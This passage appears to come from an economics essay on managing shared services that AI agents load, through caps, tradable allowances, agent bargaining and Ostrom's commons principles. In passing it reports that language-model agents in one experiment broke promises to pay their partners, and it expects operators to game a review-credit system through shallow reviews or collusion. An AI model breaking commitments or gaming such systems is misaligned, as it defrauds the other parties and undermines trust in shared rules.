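RECLAIM, the Los Angeles trading programme for nitrogen and sulphur oxides, shows the value of a price ceiling. In 2000 California ran short of electricity, and only older, dirtier power plants could meet the demand. They all needed allowances at once, and the average price of a nitrogen oxide allowance rose roughly tenfold in a year. Tietenberg reports that the rules allowed officials to suspend trading when the price passed a threshold, and that during the suspension officials charged a substantial fee per ton and spent the money on other reductions. He recommends setting such a "safety valve" in advance.

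Agents could produce a similar spike in seconds if many of them needed the same service and their tasks could not wait. In Los Angeles, RECLAIM's overlapping compliance periods let firms borrow and save a few allowances, and Tietenberg reports that this cut the excess emissions from about 19 percent to 6 percent. An agent that can postpone a task until the evening relieves a service in the same way.

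The European Union's carbon market had too many allowances after the 2008 financial crisis, because factories produced and emitted less but the supply of allowances did not adjust. By 2013 firms held a surplus of around two billion, and the price had fallen from nearly 30 euros a ton in 2008 to below 5. The EU responded with a Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Officials count the unused allowances in circulation once a year. If there are more than 833 million, they hold some back from the coming auctions, and if there are fewer than 400 million, they release 100 million from the reserve.

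The reserve responds to the number of unused allowances rather than their price. A yearly count suits firms that plan power stations decades ahead, but a web host would need to count far more often. If allowances expire within a second, no surplus can build up, and the host would need a price floor instead.

### What one allowance permits

A yearly cap does not prevent short surges. A cap that averages 500 requests a second allows about 15.8 billion requests a year. An operator holding 1 percent of those allowances could use them all in 26 minutes by sending 100,000 requests a second, without breaking any rule. The period of the cap has to match the time over which the harm occurs. A year is short enough for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, but the period may have to be one second for an overloaded server.

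Banking, which means saving allowances for later, raises the same issue. The US sulphur dioxide market allows it, and Tietenberg credits heavy banking there with early reductions and much lower costs. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, recommends it for stock pollutants, which build up over time. Server load does not build up this way. If an agent holds back a request on Monday, that does not free any capacity on Friday, and if many operators saved allowances for the same busy day, banking would make the peak worse.

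Tietenberg describes how some fisheries and water systems give each user a lasting share of the total and a separate right to take a stated amount in the current year. A host could do the same for each second instead of running 86,400 markets a day. An operator with a 2 percent share could send ten requests a second when the host can handle 500, and six when a failed machine cuts its capacity to 300. The host could change the total without renegotiating anything, and an operator with nothing to do could sell the use of its share for an hour while keeping the share itself.

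The unit matters as much as the period. One allowance per request would have the same flaw as Pay Per Crawl's single price for a whole site. A host can require more allowances for requests that use more resources, as long as it can estimate that use in advance. In fisheries, Tietenberg notes, crews with a quota on their catch often throw back low-value fish to make room for more valuable ones, and the discarded fish commonly die. An agent with a quota of requests would similarly have reason to ask for as much as possible in each one.

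Allowances that trade for each other also have to cover the same harm. If a single market covered a thousand websites and operators could use their allowances on any of them, total traffic could stay under the cap while half of it landed on one small library's site. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that when the benefits of controlling two sources are independent, tradable quantities are never the best instrument. Light traffic on one site doesn't relieve an overloaded one, so each service probably needs its own cap. The sulphur market dealt with this by letting power plants trade nationwide while holding each area to local air-quality limits.

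Separate caps also create a problem that economists call leakage. When regulators restrict one fishery, boats may move to another. Similarly, an operator that runs out of allowances for a large archive could send its agents to a smaller one with less capacity and no cap.

### Who gets the allowances, and what happens to cheats

The 500 allowances in the example are worth 2,500 cents a second. If the host gives them to the 99 existing senders, the senders keep that full value. If the host auctions them, it collects the 2,500 cents, and the senders are worse off, as they would be under a charge. Returning the 99 cents a second that they gained before the cap, about 4 percent of the revenue, would leave them no worse off. Tietenberg cites similar evidence from climate policy, where compensating users takes only a fraction of what an auction would raise.

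Most programmes have given allowances away, usually in proportion to past use, because existing users could block the law and future users could not. Newcomers then have to buy allowances that existing users got for free. Users who expect such a rule also have a reason to use more before it begins. Regulators have often issued too many allowances, as in the Netherlands, where they initially issued 10 to 25 percent too many phosphate quotas. An operator of agents could easily inflate its past use, since a million pointless requests would cost it very little. Giving each agent an equal allocation would be no better, because an operator could start more copies.

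The sulphur market had unusually strong enforcement. Every power plant it covered had to install and pay for monitors that measured emissions continuously. A company that emitted more than its allowances permitted paid a large fine and lost enough future allowances to cover the excess. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) judge in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the market performed well, and Tietenberg reports 100 percent compliance. He also warns against extreme penalties, because officials may hesitate to impose them and offenders will tie them up in appeals.

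A web host can refuse a request that arrives without an allowance, whereas an air-quality regulator cannot block emissions in this way. This works only for traffic the host can recognise as automated. Human readers would not hold allowances, so an operator that disguised its agents as people could get in without them, and the host would still need penalties for those it caught. A registry might at least improve the records. Tietenberg found that setting up permit markets exposed many errors in earlier emissions inventories, because firms and officials suddenly needed accurate figures.

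The law also has to settle how secure an allowance is. Under the US statute, a sulphur allowance is a limited authorisation to emit and not a property right. Officials can therefore tighten the cap without compensating holders, though they avoid taking allowances away arbitrarily. Website hosts would need similar freedom, because their estimates of capacity will change and may be wrong at first.

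### A cap on computation

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable "AI Allowances" for the power that companies use to run AI models. They want to reduce energy use and emissions and to help academics and smaller companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI's models answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, using about 850,000 kilowatt-hours. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would hold back research.

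A public authority would give allowances each year to companies whose computation exceeds a threshold. Companies could trade them or bank them, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding their holdings. The number a company receives is

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computation it performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computation, and C is an adjustment that could, for instance, reward clean energy. Take two companies that each perform 1,000 units, with a benchmark of 0.9 watts per unit and no adjustment. Both receive allowances for 900 watts. A company that needs only 0.8 watts per unit uses 800 and can sell 100, and one that needs 1 watt per unit has to buy 100.

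This formula rewards efficiency, but it doesn't fix a total. If both companies double their computation, their allocations eventually double too. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies improve, which would reduce the power used per unit of computation. Total power could still rise if computation grew faster than power per unit fell. They also criticise credit programmes for rewarding firms that beat a standard without limiting the total.

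They also offer a proof that companies would compute less. In their model, a company that uses x units of computation has a performance loss of 1/xᵏ, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a for each unit. It does best at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, each unit also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so the best amount becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. For example, with k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, computation falls from 1 to 0.5. A company's free allocation does not appear in the result, which matches Montgomery's finding that the initial allocation does not affect use.

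The proof covers a single year and takes the allowance price as given, without showing whether allowances would be scarce enough to have a price. If the authority issued too many, b would be zero and nothing would change. The proof also treats a company's allocation as fixed, although under the formula more computation this year can bring more allowances later. This weakens the incentive to cut back, as a refund that grows with use would. The benefit to small companies is doubtful too, because those below the threshold would receive no allowances to sell.

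AI Allowances would do little about agents' side effects on other people's systems, and Bornstein and Bedi don't claim otherwise. Computation, like tokens, is a poor measure of the load on someone else's server. More efficient models could even add to the load, since an operator could run more agents on the same allowance.

### Equal budgets for users

An allowance market favours richer operators. A hospital's agent and a speculator's agent face the same price, but the speculator may have much more money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a remedy taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would spend it in auctions for scarce resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority slots for urgent tasks.

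Dworkin's standard of fairness is an envy test. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One wins a priority slot for 70 credits and keeps 30, and the other wins access to a dataset for 40 and keeps 60. The outcome passes if neither would prefer the other's purchase and remaining credits to their own. Each budget belongs to a user rather than an agent, so users can't get more credits by starting more agents, provided the system can tell users apart.

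Tomašev and colleagues see several weaknesses. More capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they win, and people without agents would be left out of the auction. Equal budgets can also lower the total value of what gets done, a loss economists call the price of fairness. The proposal, which has not been put into practice, divides a resource among users but, like Vickrey's auction, doesn't determine how much of it to offer.

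### Hoarding and fast traders

A trader corners a market by buying enough of the supply to set the price that others pay. Doing so would not be profitable in the shared-service example. Someone who bought all 500 allowances and resold only 400 could charge 6 cents for each, but would take in 2,400 cents instead of the 2,500 from reselling all 500.

Buying up all the allowances becomes profitable when some buyers can't wait. Suppose concert tickets go on sale, and in that second 200 requests are worth 50 cents each while hundreds of others are worth 5 cents. A trading program that had bought all 500 allowances at 5 cents could sell 200 of them at 50 cents, taking in 10,000 cents, and let the other 300 expire. The ticket buyers would pay ten times the ordinary price, and 300 requests worth 1,500 cents in total would never be sent. An operator might also hoard allowances to shut out a competitor.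 A search company could buy up the allowances for a news site so that a rival's crawler could not fetch the day's stories.

Market power has rarely been a serious problem in permit markets, according to Tietenberg, partly because many of them limit how much one holder can own. New Zealand's limits range from 20 to 35 percent of a fishery's quota, depending on the species, and Iceland's limit for cod is 10 percent. In the sulphur market, officials also kept a reserve of allowances to sell at a high fixed price if hoarders refused to supply newcomers, though they never needed to use it. Holders in that market had to put about 3 percent of their allowances into a public auction every year.

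These safeguards protected power companies and fishing crews from rivals who traded at human speed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could trade and negotiate far faster than people can supervise, though their evidence comes from high-frequency share trading rather than permit markets. A yearly auction does not help an agent that needs an allowance immediately. A fast program could buy up a reserve and resell it unless the host made reserve allowances non-transferable. A limit on holdings works only if the host can tell that several accounts belong to one operator.

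Short-lived allowances make long-term hoarding impossible, because an unused allowance is worthless a second later. But a program that reaches the host first can still buy up the supply for that second. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a remedy for a similar problem on stock exchanges. An exchange would collect orders over a short interval and fill them together at a single price, so that arriving a thousandth of a second earlier wouldn't help.

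In the concert example, the trading program would have to bid against the ticket buyers before it held any allowances. To take all 500, it would need to outbid 200 requests worth 50 cents each. If winners pay the highest losing bid, it would pay 50 cents per allowance, or 25,000 cents in total, for allowances it could resell for about 10,000 cents. The auction protects only agents that know what they need when it takes place. An agent whose task becomes urgent just afterwards must wait for the next auction or buy from whoever holds the allowances.

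## Can agents bargain their way to a good outcome?

Someone outside the market has to set the rate of a Pigouvian charge or the size of a cap, usually without knowing how large the damage is. Coase's alternative is to let the two sides of a conflict settle it themselves. Bargaining over small harms usually costs too much to be worthwhile, but that could change if AI agents can negotiate for almost nothing.

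### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crop. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. A ton sells for 1 dollar, so the successive steers cost the farmer 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars. Suppose the cattle-raiser has room for four steers and makes 2.50 dollars on each.

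If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage his steers do, he keeps two, because a third would earn 2.50 dollars and cost him 3. If the law lets cattle roam, he starts with four. Removing the fourth steer is worth 4 dollars to the farmer and removing the third is worth 3, while the cattle-raiser gives up only 2.50 for each. Both gain if the farmer pays him between 5 and 7 dollars in total to remove those two. The farmer won't pay enough to remove the second steer, which does only 2 dollars of damage, so the herd ends up at two under either law.

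The law does affect who pays. When the cattle-raiser is liable, he earns 5 dollars, pays 3 in damages and keeps 2. When he is not liable, he ends up with 10 to 12 dollars, and the farmer loses 8 to 10.

The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem. It requires zero transaction costs as well as clear rights. Coase treated this as a benchmark and did not think real bargaining worked this way. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards studying economies with positive transaction costs.

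### The hopeful case

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could bring real life much closer to the benchmark. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He envisions everyone having a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them in the background.

Suppose a family has a child with asthma. Their agent announces a "clean air fee" for diesel trucks that enter the street, and a delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents waive the fee or even pay her to come through. A ban on trucks would treat essential and trivial trips alike, and a single charge for every street would not reflect that fumes matter more on some streets than on others.

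Agents could also organise people who are now too scattered to bargain. Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Each resident would lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but their agents could immediately form a coalition and negotiate one price for the whole group. In his proposal, the state would still define rights, run the courts that enforce these deals and forbid catastrophic risks, no matter how much anyone offered to pay.

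*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives economic reasons why agents might bargain their way to a good outcome. Software may be able to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low marginal cost. People hurry negotiations because their time is scarce, but an agent can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. For example, it could begin bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

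Bargaining could also help a crowded website. Suppose moving a crawler's work to the night would cost its operator $1 and save an archive $20 in daytime slowdowns. A general charge is unlikely to match this pair's costs exactly, but two agents that know their own side's costs could find the deal in a second.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect cheap negotiation to cause congestion. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants send more of them, and employers have to work harder to find the right person. Bargaining has the same weakness because it takes up the attention of whoever has to answer. If 1,000 tenants' agents each opened talks with 50 landlords, the landlords would face 50,000 conversations that could lead to at most 1,000 leases. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond in part by charging for each post, which brings back a price on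 use.

Platforms may also prefer to keep negotiation difficult. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild points out that a platform can restrict how outside agents communicate with its customers and sellers. Switching then stays hard, and the platform keeps much of the gain that easier bargaining would have given to others.

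### Private information and hold-outs

Even free negotiation can fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Suppose access to a database is worth between 0 and 100 cents to an operator, and providing it costs the host between 0 and 100 cents. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A deal is worthwhile whenever the value exceeds the cost, which happens half the time. But the operator gains by understating the value and the host by overstating the cost, so some worthwhile deals fall through.

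Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no bargaining procedure can avoid this if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. In this example, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents, so deals happen in 28 percent of cases instead of 50 percent. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gain on average. Faster agents can't raise this figure, because the loss comes from the incentive to misstate costs and values. Agents could do better if they could prove their figures to each other. A host might be able to prove its cost with server records, but an operator would find it hard to prove how much a page is worth to it.

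Hold-outs make the problem worse in groups. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each homeowner has a reason to demand most of the profit. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns these figures into one offer at a common price. He argues that owners then do best by entering their true figure, because an inflated one can prevent the deal but doesn't raise their own payment.

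This is not quite right if everyone has to agree. If ten owners have true minimums of 10,000 dollars, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000, the lowest common price they will all accept is 100,000 dollars each, or a million in total. A developer who would gain 800,000 dollars from the project would turn the deal down, although the owners' losses add up to only 550,000. The owner with the highest minimum also sets the price for everyone, so exaggerating that minimum does raise the payment if the developer can afford it. The club could instead pay each owner their stated minimum, but then all ten would have a reason to exaggerate.

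George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that this problem gets much worse in larger groups. Under fairly general conditions, if every member can veto a deal and nobody subsidises it, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even when the deal would certainly benefit the group as a whole. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents can agree on a price instantly only if the residents let it overrule some of them.

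Krier proposes two further rules against inflated demands. Owners who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. At 1 percent a year, a claim of $10 million would cost $100,000 annually. Any coalition that vetoed a project would also have to reimburse the people who lost by its refusal. These rules could work, but they make the bargaining less voluntary. Someone has to impose the fee on owners who never agreed to it, including those who really would suffer a great loss. Owners who must compensate others for refusing no longer have the full right to refuse.

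### Rights and wealth

Bargaining also requires the parties to know what legal rights each starts with. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser know whether the law lets cattle roam, but the law on AI companies' use of web content is unsettled. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026, while dozens of other authors, artists and firms have gone to court. Those disputes concern copyright, and a licence to use the text does not necessarily settle whether an operator may load a public server until it slows down.

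Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should start with which right. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He also concedes that the starting rights can affect the outcome as well as who pays, because people can only offer money they have.

Suppose a crawler earns its operator 60 dollars a day and causes outages that a small volunteer archive would accept only for at least 100 dollars a day. If the archive has the right to refuse, the crawler stays out, because its operator won't pay that much. If the operator has the right to crawl, the archive would have to pay at least 60 dollars a day to stop it, but can spare only 30, so the crawler continues. Payments to stay away would also attract more crawlers, and an operator could invent extra crawlers to collect more payments.

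To offset unequal wealth, Krier suggests that governments give everyone a basic agent or a budget of computing credits, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Credits would give the archive a better negotiator but not 60 dollars a day. For fundamental community decisions, he would give each person's agent an equal vote instead of a budget, which gives up the market's measure of how much each person cares.

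### Staying out of the deal

In the shared-service example, 99 independent senders gain 1 cent a second each. If they all agreed to limit their total to 500 requests, they could share 2,500 cents, or about 25 cents each. If one refuses and the other 98 act as a single sender, the service has two independent senders, and each side gains 1,111 cents. The outsider keeps the full 1,111 cents, while the 98 members split theirs and get about 11 cents each.

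Smaller agreements do worse. If 91 senders join and eight stay out, the agreement acts as one sender, making nine independent senders that each gain 100 cents. The 91 members split their 100 cents and get about 1.1 cents apiece. With fewer than 91 members, they would be better off with no agreement, because the outsiders take up most of the capacity that the members free. Every sender therefore prefers to stay out while others form an agreement.

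*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a related argument about firms that replace workers with AI. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole cost saving, s, but the displaced worker then spends less, and the lost spending, ℓ, is spread over all N firms in the sector. If k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, a firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that maximises the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k.

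If M firms join a coalition, they take account of the losses they cause one another but not of those they cause outsiders. They automate a share

(s − Mℓ/N)/k

which exceeds the best level by ℓ(1 − M/N)/k. The excess disappears only when every firm joins. The table uses values from the paper's own illustrations, with seven firms, s at 70 percent of a wage, ℓ at 35 percent and k equal to one wage. The gains follow from its profit formula and compare each firm's profit with what it would earn if no firm automated.

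| Firms in the agreement | Tasks members automate | Tasks outsiders automate | Member's gain (% of original wage bill) | Outsider's gain (% of original wage bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | – | 1.6 |
| Six | 40% | 65% | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All seven | 35% | – | 6.1 | – |

All seven firms do better with a full agreement than with none. But a firm that leaves raises its gain from 6.1 to 9.1 percent if the other six keep an agreement among themselves. The same formula implies that any agreement among more than three firms will lose members in this way.

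Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the full coalition won't form. Firms won't keep a promise to hold back, since each profits from automating more whatever the others do. The harm is spread over many firms, and each one's contribution is too small to justify a separate negotiation. Rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, so they can't write a contract about it. And automation is costly to reverse, which makes later punishment less useful. Talk alone therefore changes nothing, even if it is free and everyone understands the problem. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, and recommend a tax on automation instead.

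That conclusion depends on what counts as a transaction cost. Coase's benchmark includes free enforcement, and two of the four reasons are failures of enforcement. With binding contracts, each firm could sign on condition that all the others did, and a single refusal would leave everyone with 1.6 percent. But firms may not believe that condition. If one firm refuses, the other six can still get 4.8 percent by going ahead without it, so the firm that refused can expect them to proceed.

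Enforcing an agreement may be easier for web traffic, because a host can count requests, while a firm can't count its rivals' automated tasks. But a sender still gains by staying out of the agreement. A host can remove that gain if it can refuse requests from senders who stay out, but a host with that power can also set a charge or a cap without every sender's consent.

The paper also considers workers whose AI agents bargain for severance pay. Severance makes automation less attractive and gives displaced workers more to spend, so it reduces excess automation. Some excess remains because much of the harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in a firm's talks with its workers. The whole argument rests on a theoretical model of identical firms, which measures only this kind of harm.

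### What agents do when they trade

In a blog experiment, Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could do without money. Each of N agents started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Barter can be difficult even among three agents. If A wants B's good, B wants C's and C wants A's, no two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, so one has to accept something it doesn't want and trade it on. Larger groups have longer chains like this and more possible partners to check.

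Imas and Krishnan then added a central planner, which helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and the agents never used them as money, although in conversation the models described this as sensible. When the experimenters set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, every agent achieved its goal, and the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square.

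The experiment concerns private goods, so no trade harmed a bystander and nobody could benefit by staying out. It therefore tests only the mechanics of bargaining, which agents should find easy. The planner's poor result suggests that the agents' own limits mattered, since a program given who has what and who wants what can compute the swaps directly. The exchange worked, but its designers supplied it rather than leaving the agents to create it through bargaining.

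Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on enforcement in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model play on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest are red for one player and blue for the other, so they often need each other's help to reach the goal. Reaching it earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

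In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but they can later break the promise. Across six models, players failed to pay 32 percent of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreed terms into structured data, both players approved the result, and a program transferred the chips. Average joint scores over 80 boards rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On the 20 boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, compared with 61 percent without a contract.

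Contracts left in ordinary language made things worse on those boards, and both players finished in only 46 percent of games. A judge model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether it covered a proposed move. The agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but players offered about half as many further trades. They cited the existing contract in 94 percent of their refusals, compared with 74 percent under coded contracts. Relying on the contract was usually a mistake, because players still needed further trades to reach the goal.

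On 40 other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. That is good for equality but gives the stronger player little reason to sign. Another contract let players promise each other points for finishing, which is closer to the side payments in Coase's example. Those deals were often very unequal. On 39 percent of these boards, only one player received any points from the other.

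The gains from coded contracts are probably real, though Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board. Enforcement was automatic and free, and there were only two players, each facing a copy of itself in a single game. The study provides little evidence about how such contracts would work among a hundred operators with different models, where staying out is an option.

### Rules that don't fit together

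Jurcys and Fenwick want authors to have agents that sell licences to their work, and they see this as a market close to the one Coase imagined. They also describe how negotiations could fail even when every agent follows its instructions. If an author's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent leaves after two, they never reach a deal, even if the discounted price would suit both. Two people would probably notice the misunderstanding, but agents could repeat it in thousands of negotiations before anyone checked.

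Simultaneous requests can cause a different failure. In another of Jurcys and Fenwick's examples, a dozen agents ask for the same work at once, and the author's agent takes this as strong demand and raises the price. If each buyer would pay up to 10 cents and the author would accept 4, a price of 12 cents loses all twelve deals and 72 cents of possible gain. Copies of a text don't run out, so the number of buyers was no reason to charge more. If a work has co-authors, one author's agent may grant permission while the other's refuses. These cases are hypothetical, and Jurcys and Fenwick give no data on how often they occur. Common protocols could prevent some of them, but someone has to write the protocols and get both sides to adopt them.

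Operators also choose their negotiating agents strategically. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* gives an invented example in which each side picks a strong or a cheap model, and one side can add a pricing tool that gives it more bargaining power. When each side chooses what is best for itself, both pick cheap models, the tool is added, and each receives a payoff of 3.90. Two strong models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. In another example, one operator prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. Both lose if their agents can't understand each other, but each would rather have the other switch.

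## Do Ostrom's principles carry over to AI agents?

A bargain settles one conflict, and the parties must bargain again over the next. Many farming and fishing communities have instead agreed on standing rules for a shared resource and enforced them for generations. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom asked what the lasting arrangements had in common.

Ostrom worked mainly from other researchers' field studies of Swiss pastures, Japanese mountain villages, irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines, and fisheries and water projects that had failed or were struggling. The successful institutions were between 100 and 1,000 years old, and the resources she studied supported between 50 and 15,000 people each. The rules differed so much from place to place that she couldn't recommend any particular one, so she looked for more general features and arrived at eight design principles. *Commons-Governed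 Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) says that long-lived institutions tend to follow these principles and failed ones tend to violate them.

| Principle | A human case | A possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land gained no right to graze the common pasture. | A service admits only agents whose requests carry a registered operator's signature. |
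| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, with duties that match benefits | Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing sites and moved one site along each day, because the fish migrate along the coast. | Limits follow the server's load, and heavy users contribute more to its upkeep. |
| 3. Collective choice: most people affected by the rules can help change them | Members of Philippine irrigation societies set their own rules and elected their own officials. | Operators vote on the limits, perhaps through their agents. |
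| 4. Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them | On Spanish canals, the farmer next in line waited nearby and could see whether a neighbour kept the water too long. | The service publishes each operator's use, and the other operators' agents check it. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Guards in Japanese villages demanded cash or saké for small offences, and a village could eventually banish a persistent offender. | The service slows an operator's traffic for a minute, then for a day, and finally blocks it. |
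| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral and decides cases without lawyers. | An arbitrator reads the logs and rules within minutes, and either side can appeal to a person. |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Canadian officials did not recognise the local rules of fishers at Port Lameron, Nova Scotia, and Ostrom judged the arrangement fragile. | Competition law lets rival operators agree on limits without treating them as a cartel. |
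| 8. Nested levels of organisation in larger systems | Nine Philippine irrigation societies formed a federation to maintain a shared dam. | Each website sets its own limits, and a federation of websites keeps a common register of operators. |

Most of these counterparts are hypothetical, but people have built parts of some. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a journal for research agents with a rule that matches duties to benefits. Operators earn credits when their agents review papers and spend credits to submit papers. Törnberg expects some operators to collect credits through shallow reviews or collusion, so he suggests reviewing the reviews.

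Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the notes that agents share as a commons. Their system separates private notes from shared ones, records where each shared note came from and lets a person settle disputes. Before these rules existed, three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. The evidence comes from a single system without a comparison group, so it can't show how much the rules helped.

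### Why start with a small penalty?

Ostrom explained that a penalty as small as a bottle of saké can work because most people will keep a rule as long as they believe that others are keeping it too. A small penalty shows the offender that someone noticed, and it reassures everyone else that the guards are doing their job. It also does little damage when the offender made an honest mistake or faced an emergency. The community saves its heavy penalties for people who keep breaking the rules.

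The reasoning behind graduated penalties applies fairly well to agents. An agent may flood a server because of a bug, and slowing its traffic for a minute gives the operator time to fix the problem. But penalties can rise only if someone connects the second offence with the first, and an operator that replaces a penalised copy with a new one may start again at the lowest penalty.

*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) describes how the programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, keep faulty code out of it. Maintainers reject poor contributions, often with an explanation, and may ban people who repeatedly ignore their feedback. In 2021 they discovered that researchers at the University of Minnesota had been submitting bugs on purpose, and they banned everyone who used one of the university's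 email addresses. The equivalent for AI agents is to penalise the operator instead of a single copy of an agent, because the operator can't replace itself as easily as it can replace a copy. The Minnesota ban also affected people who had done nothing wrong, and a ban on a large operator would affect its customers in the same way.

### Evidence from villages and laboratories

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They found the principles well supported overall but split three of them in two. For example, they separated the boundary of the resource from the boundary of the user group, because a village may know who its members are but not how far its groundwater extends. They also reported criticism that the principles omit social conditions such as trust, and warned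 against using them as a blueprint.

Separating cause from effect is hard in field studies. Neighbours who get on well may find it easier both to hold meetings and to protect their forest, even if the meetings don't help protect it. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner therefore ran laboratory experiments, which they reported in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as total use grew.

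In the version with larger budgets, groups that could neither talk nor punish earned 21 percent of the most they could have made from the resource. When players could pay a fee to fine one another but still couldn't talk, they earned 37 percent, but only 9 percent after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that could talk repeatedly but not fine anyone earned 73 percent. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines earned the most, at 93 percent, or 90 percent after fees and fines.

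Fines without an agreement left people worse off than no fines at all, which is a concern for any plan to govern agents with automatic penalties alone. A program can impose a fine almost instantly, but the groups that did well had first agreed on how much each member should take.

### What the principles take for granted

The people in Ostrom's successful cases shared a past and expected to share a future. A family in Törbel could not change its identity, and its neighbours would remember for years if it put too many cows on the pasture. Törnberg points out that agents lack such a lasting identity, because their operators can copy, replace or reconfigure them.

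*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) gives an example from OpenClaw, an open system for running agents. After uploading 1,184 malicious add-ons to its public registry, an attacker could return under a new account as long as that account was a week old. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it used. The members of an agents' commons would then be the agents' operators rather than the agents themselves.

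Members also have to recognise one another for reputation to work. Monitoring could be easier among agents than among farmers, because a server can log every request and publish the totals, while a Spanish irrigator could watch only his neighbours. But the log is useful only if operators sign their requests, and many now disguise their bots as people.

The shared-service example shows why a stake in the future matters. Suppose the 99 senders agree to hold their total to 500 requests a second, and all of them will permanently stop limiting their requests if anyone cheats. Each sender gains about 25 cents a second while the agreement lasts. A lone cheater gains the most by sending about 253 requests a second, which earns it 638 cents a second until the others react. After that, every sender gains 1 cent a second.

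Let a round be the time it takes the others to react, and let δ be the chance that a sender is still there for the next round. With the gains rounded, a sender that cares only about its own total keeps the agreement if

25/(1 − δ) ≥ 638 + δ/(1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least 0.96. The sender must therefore expect to stay for about 26 rounds. An agent started to buy one ticket won't be there that long. Its operator may be, and if monitoring is fast, 26 rounds could pass in less than a minute. An operator that needs an archive only once, to copy all of it, has little stake in the archive's future however fast the monitoring is.

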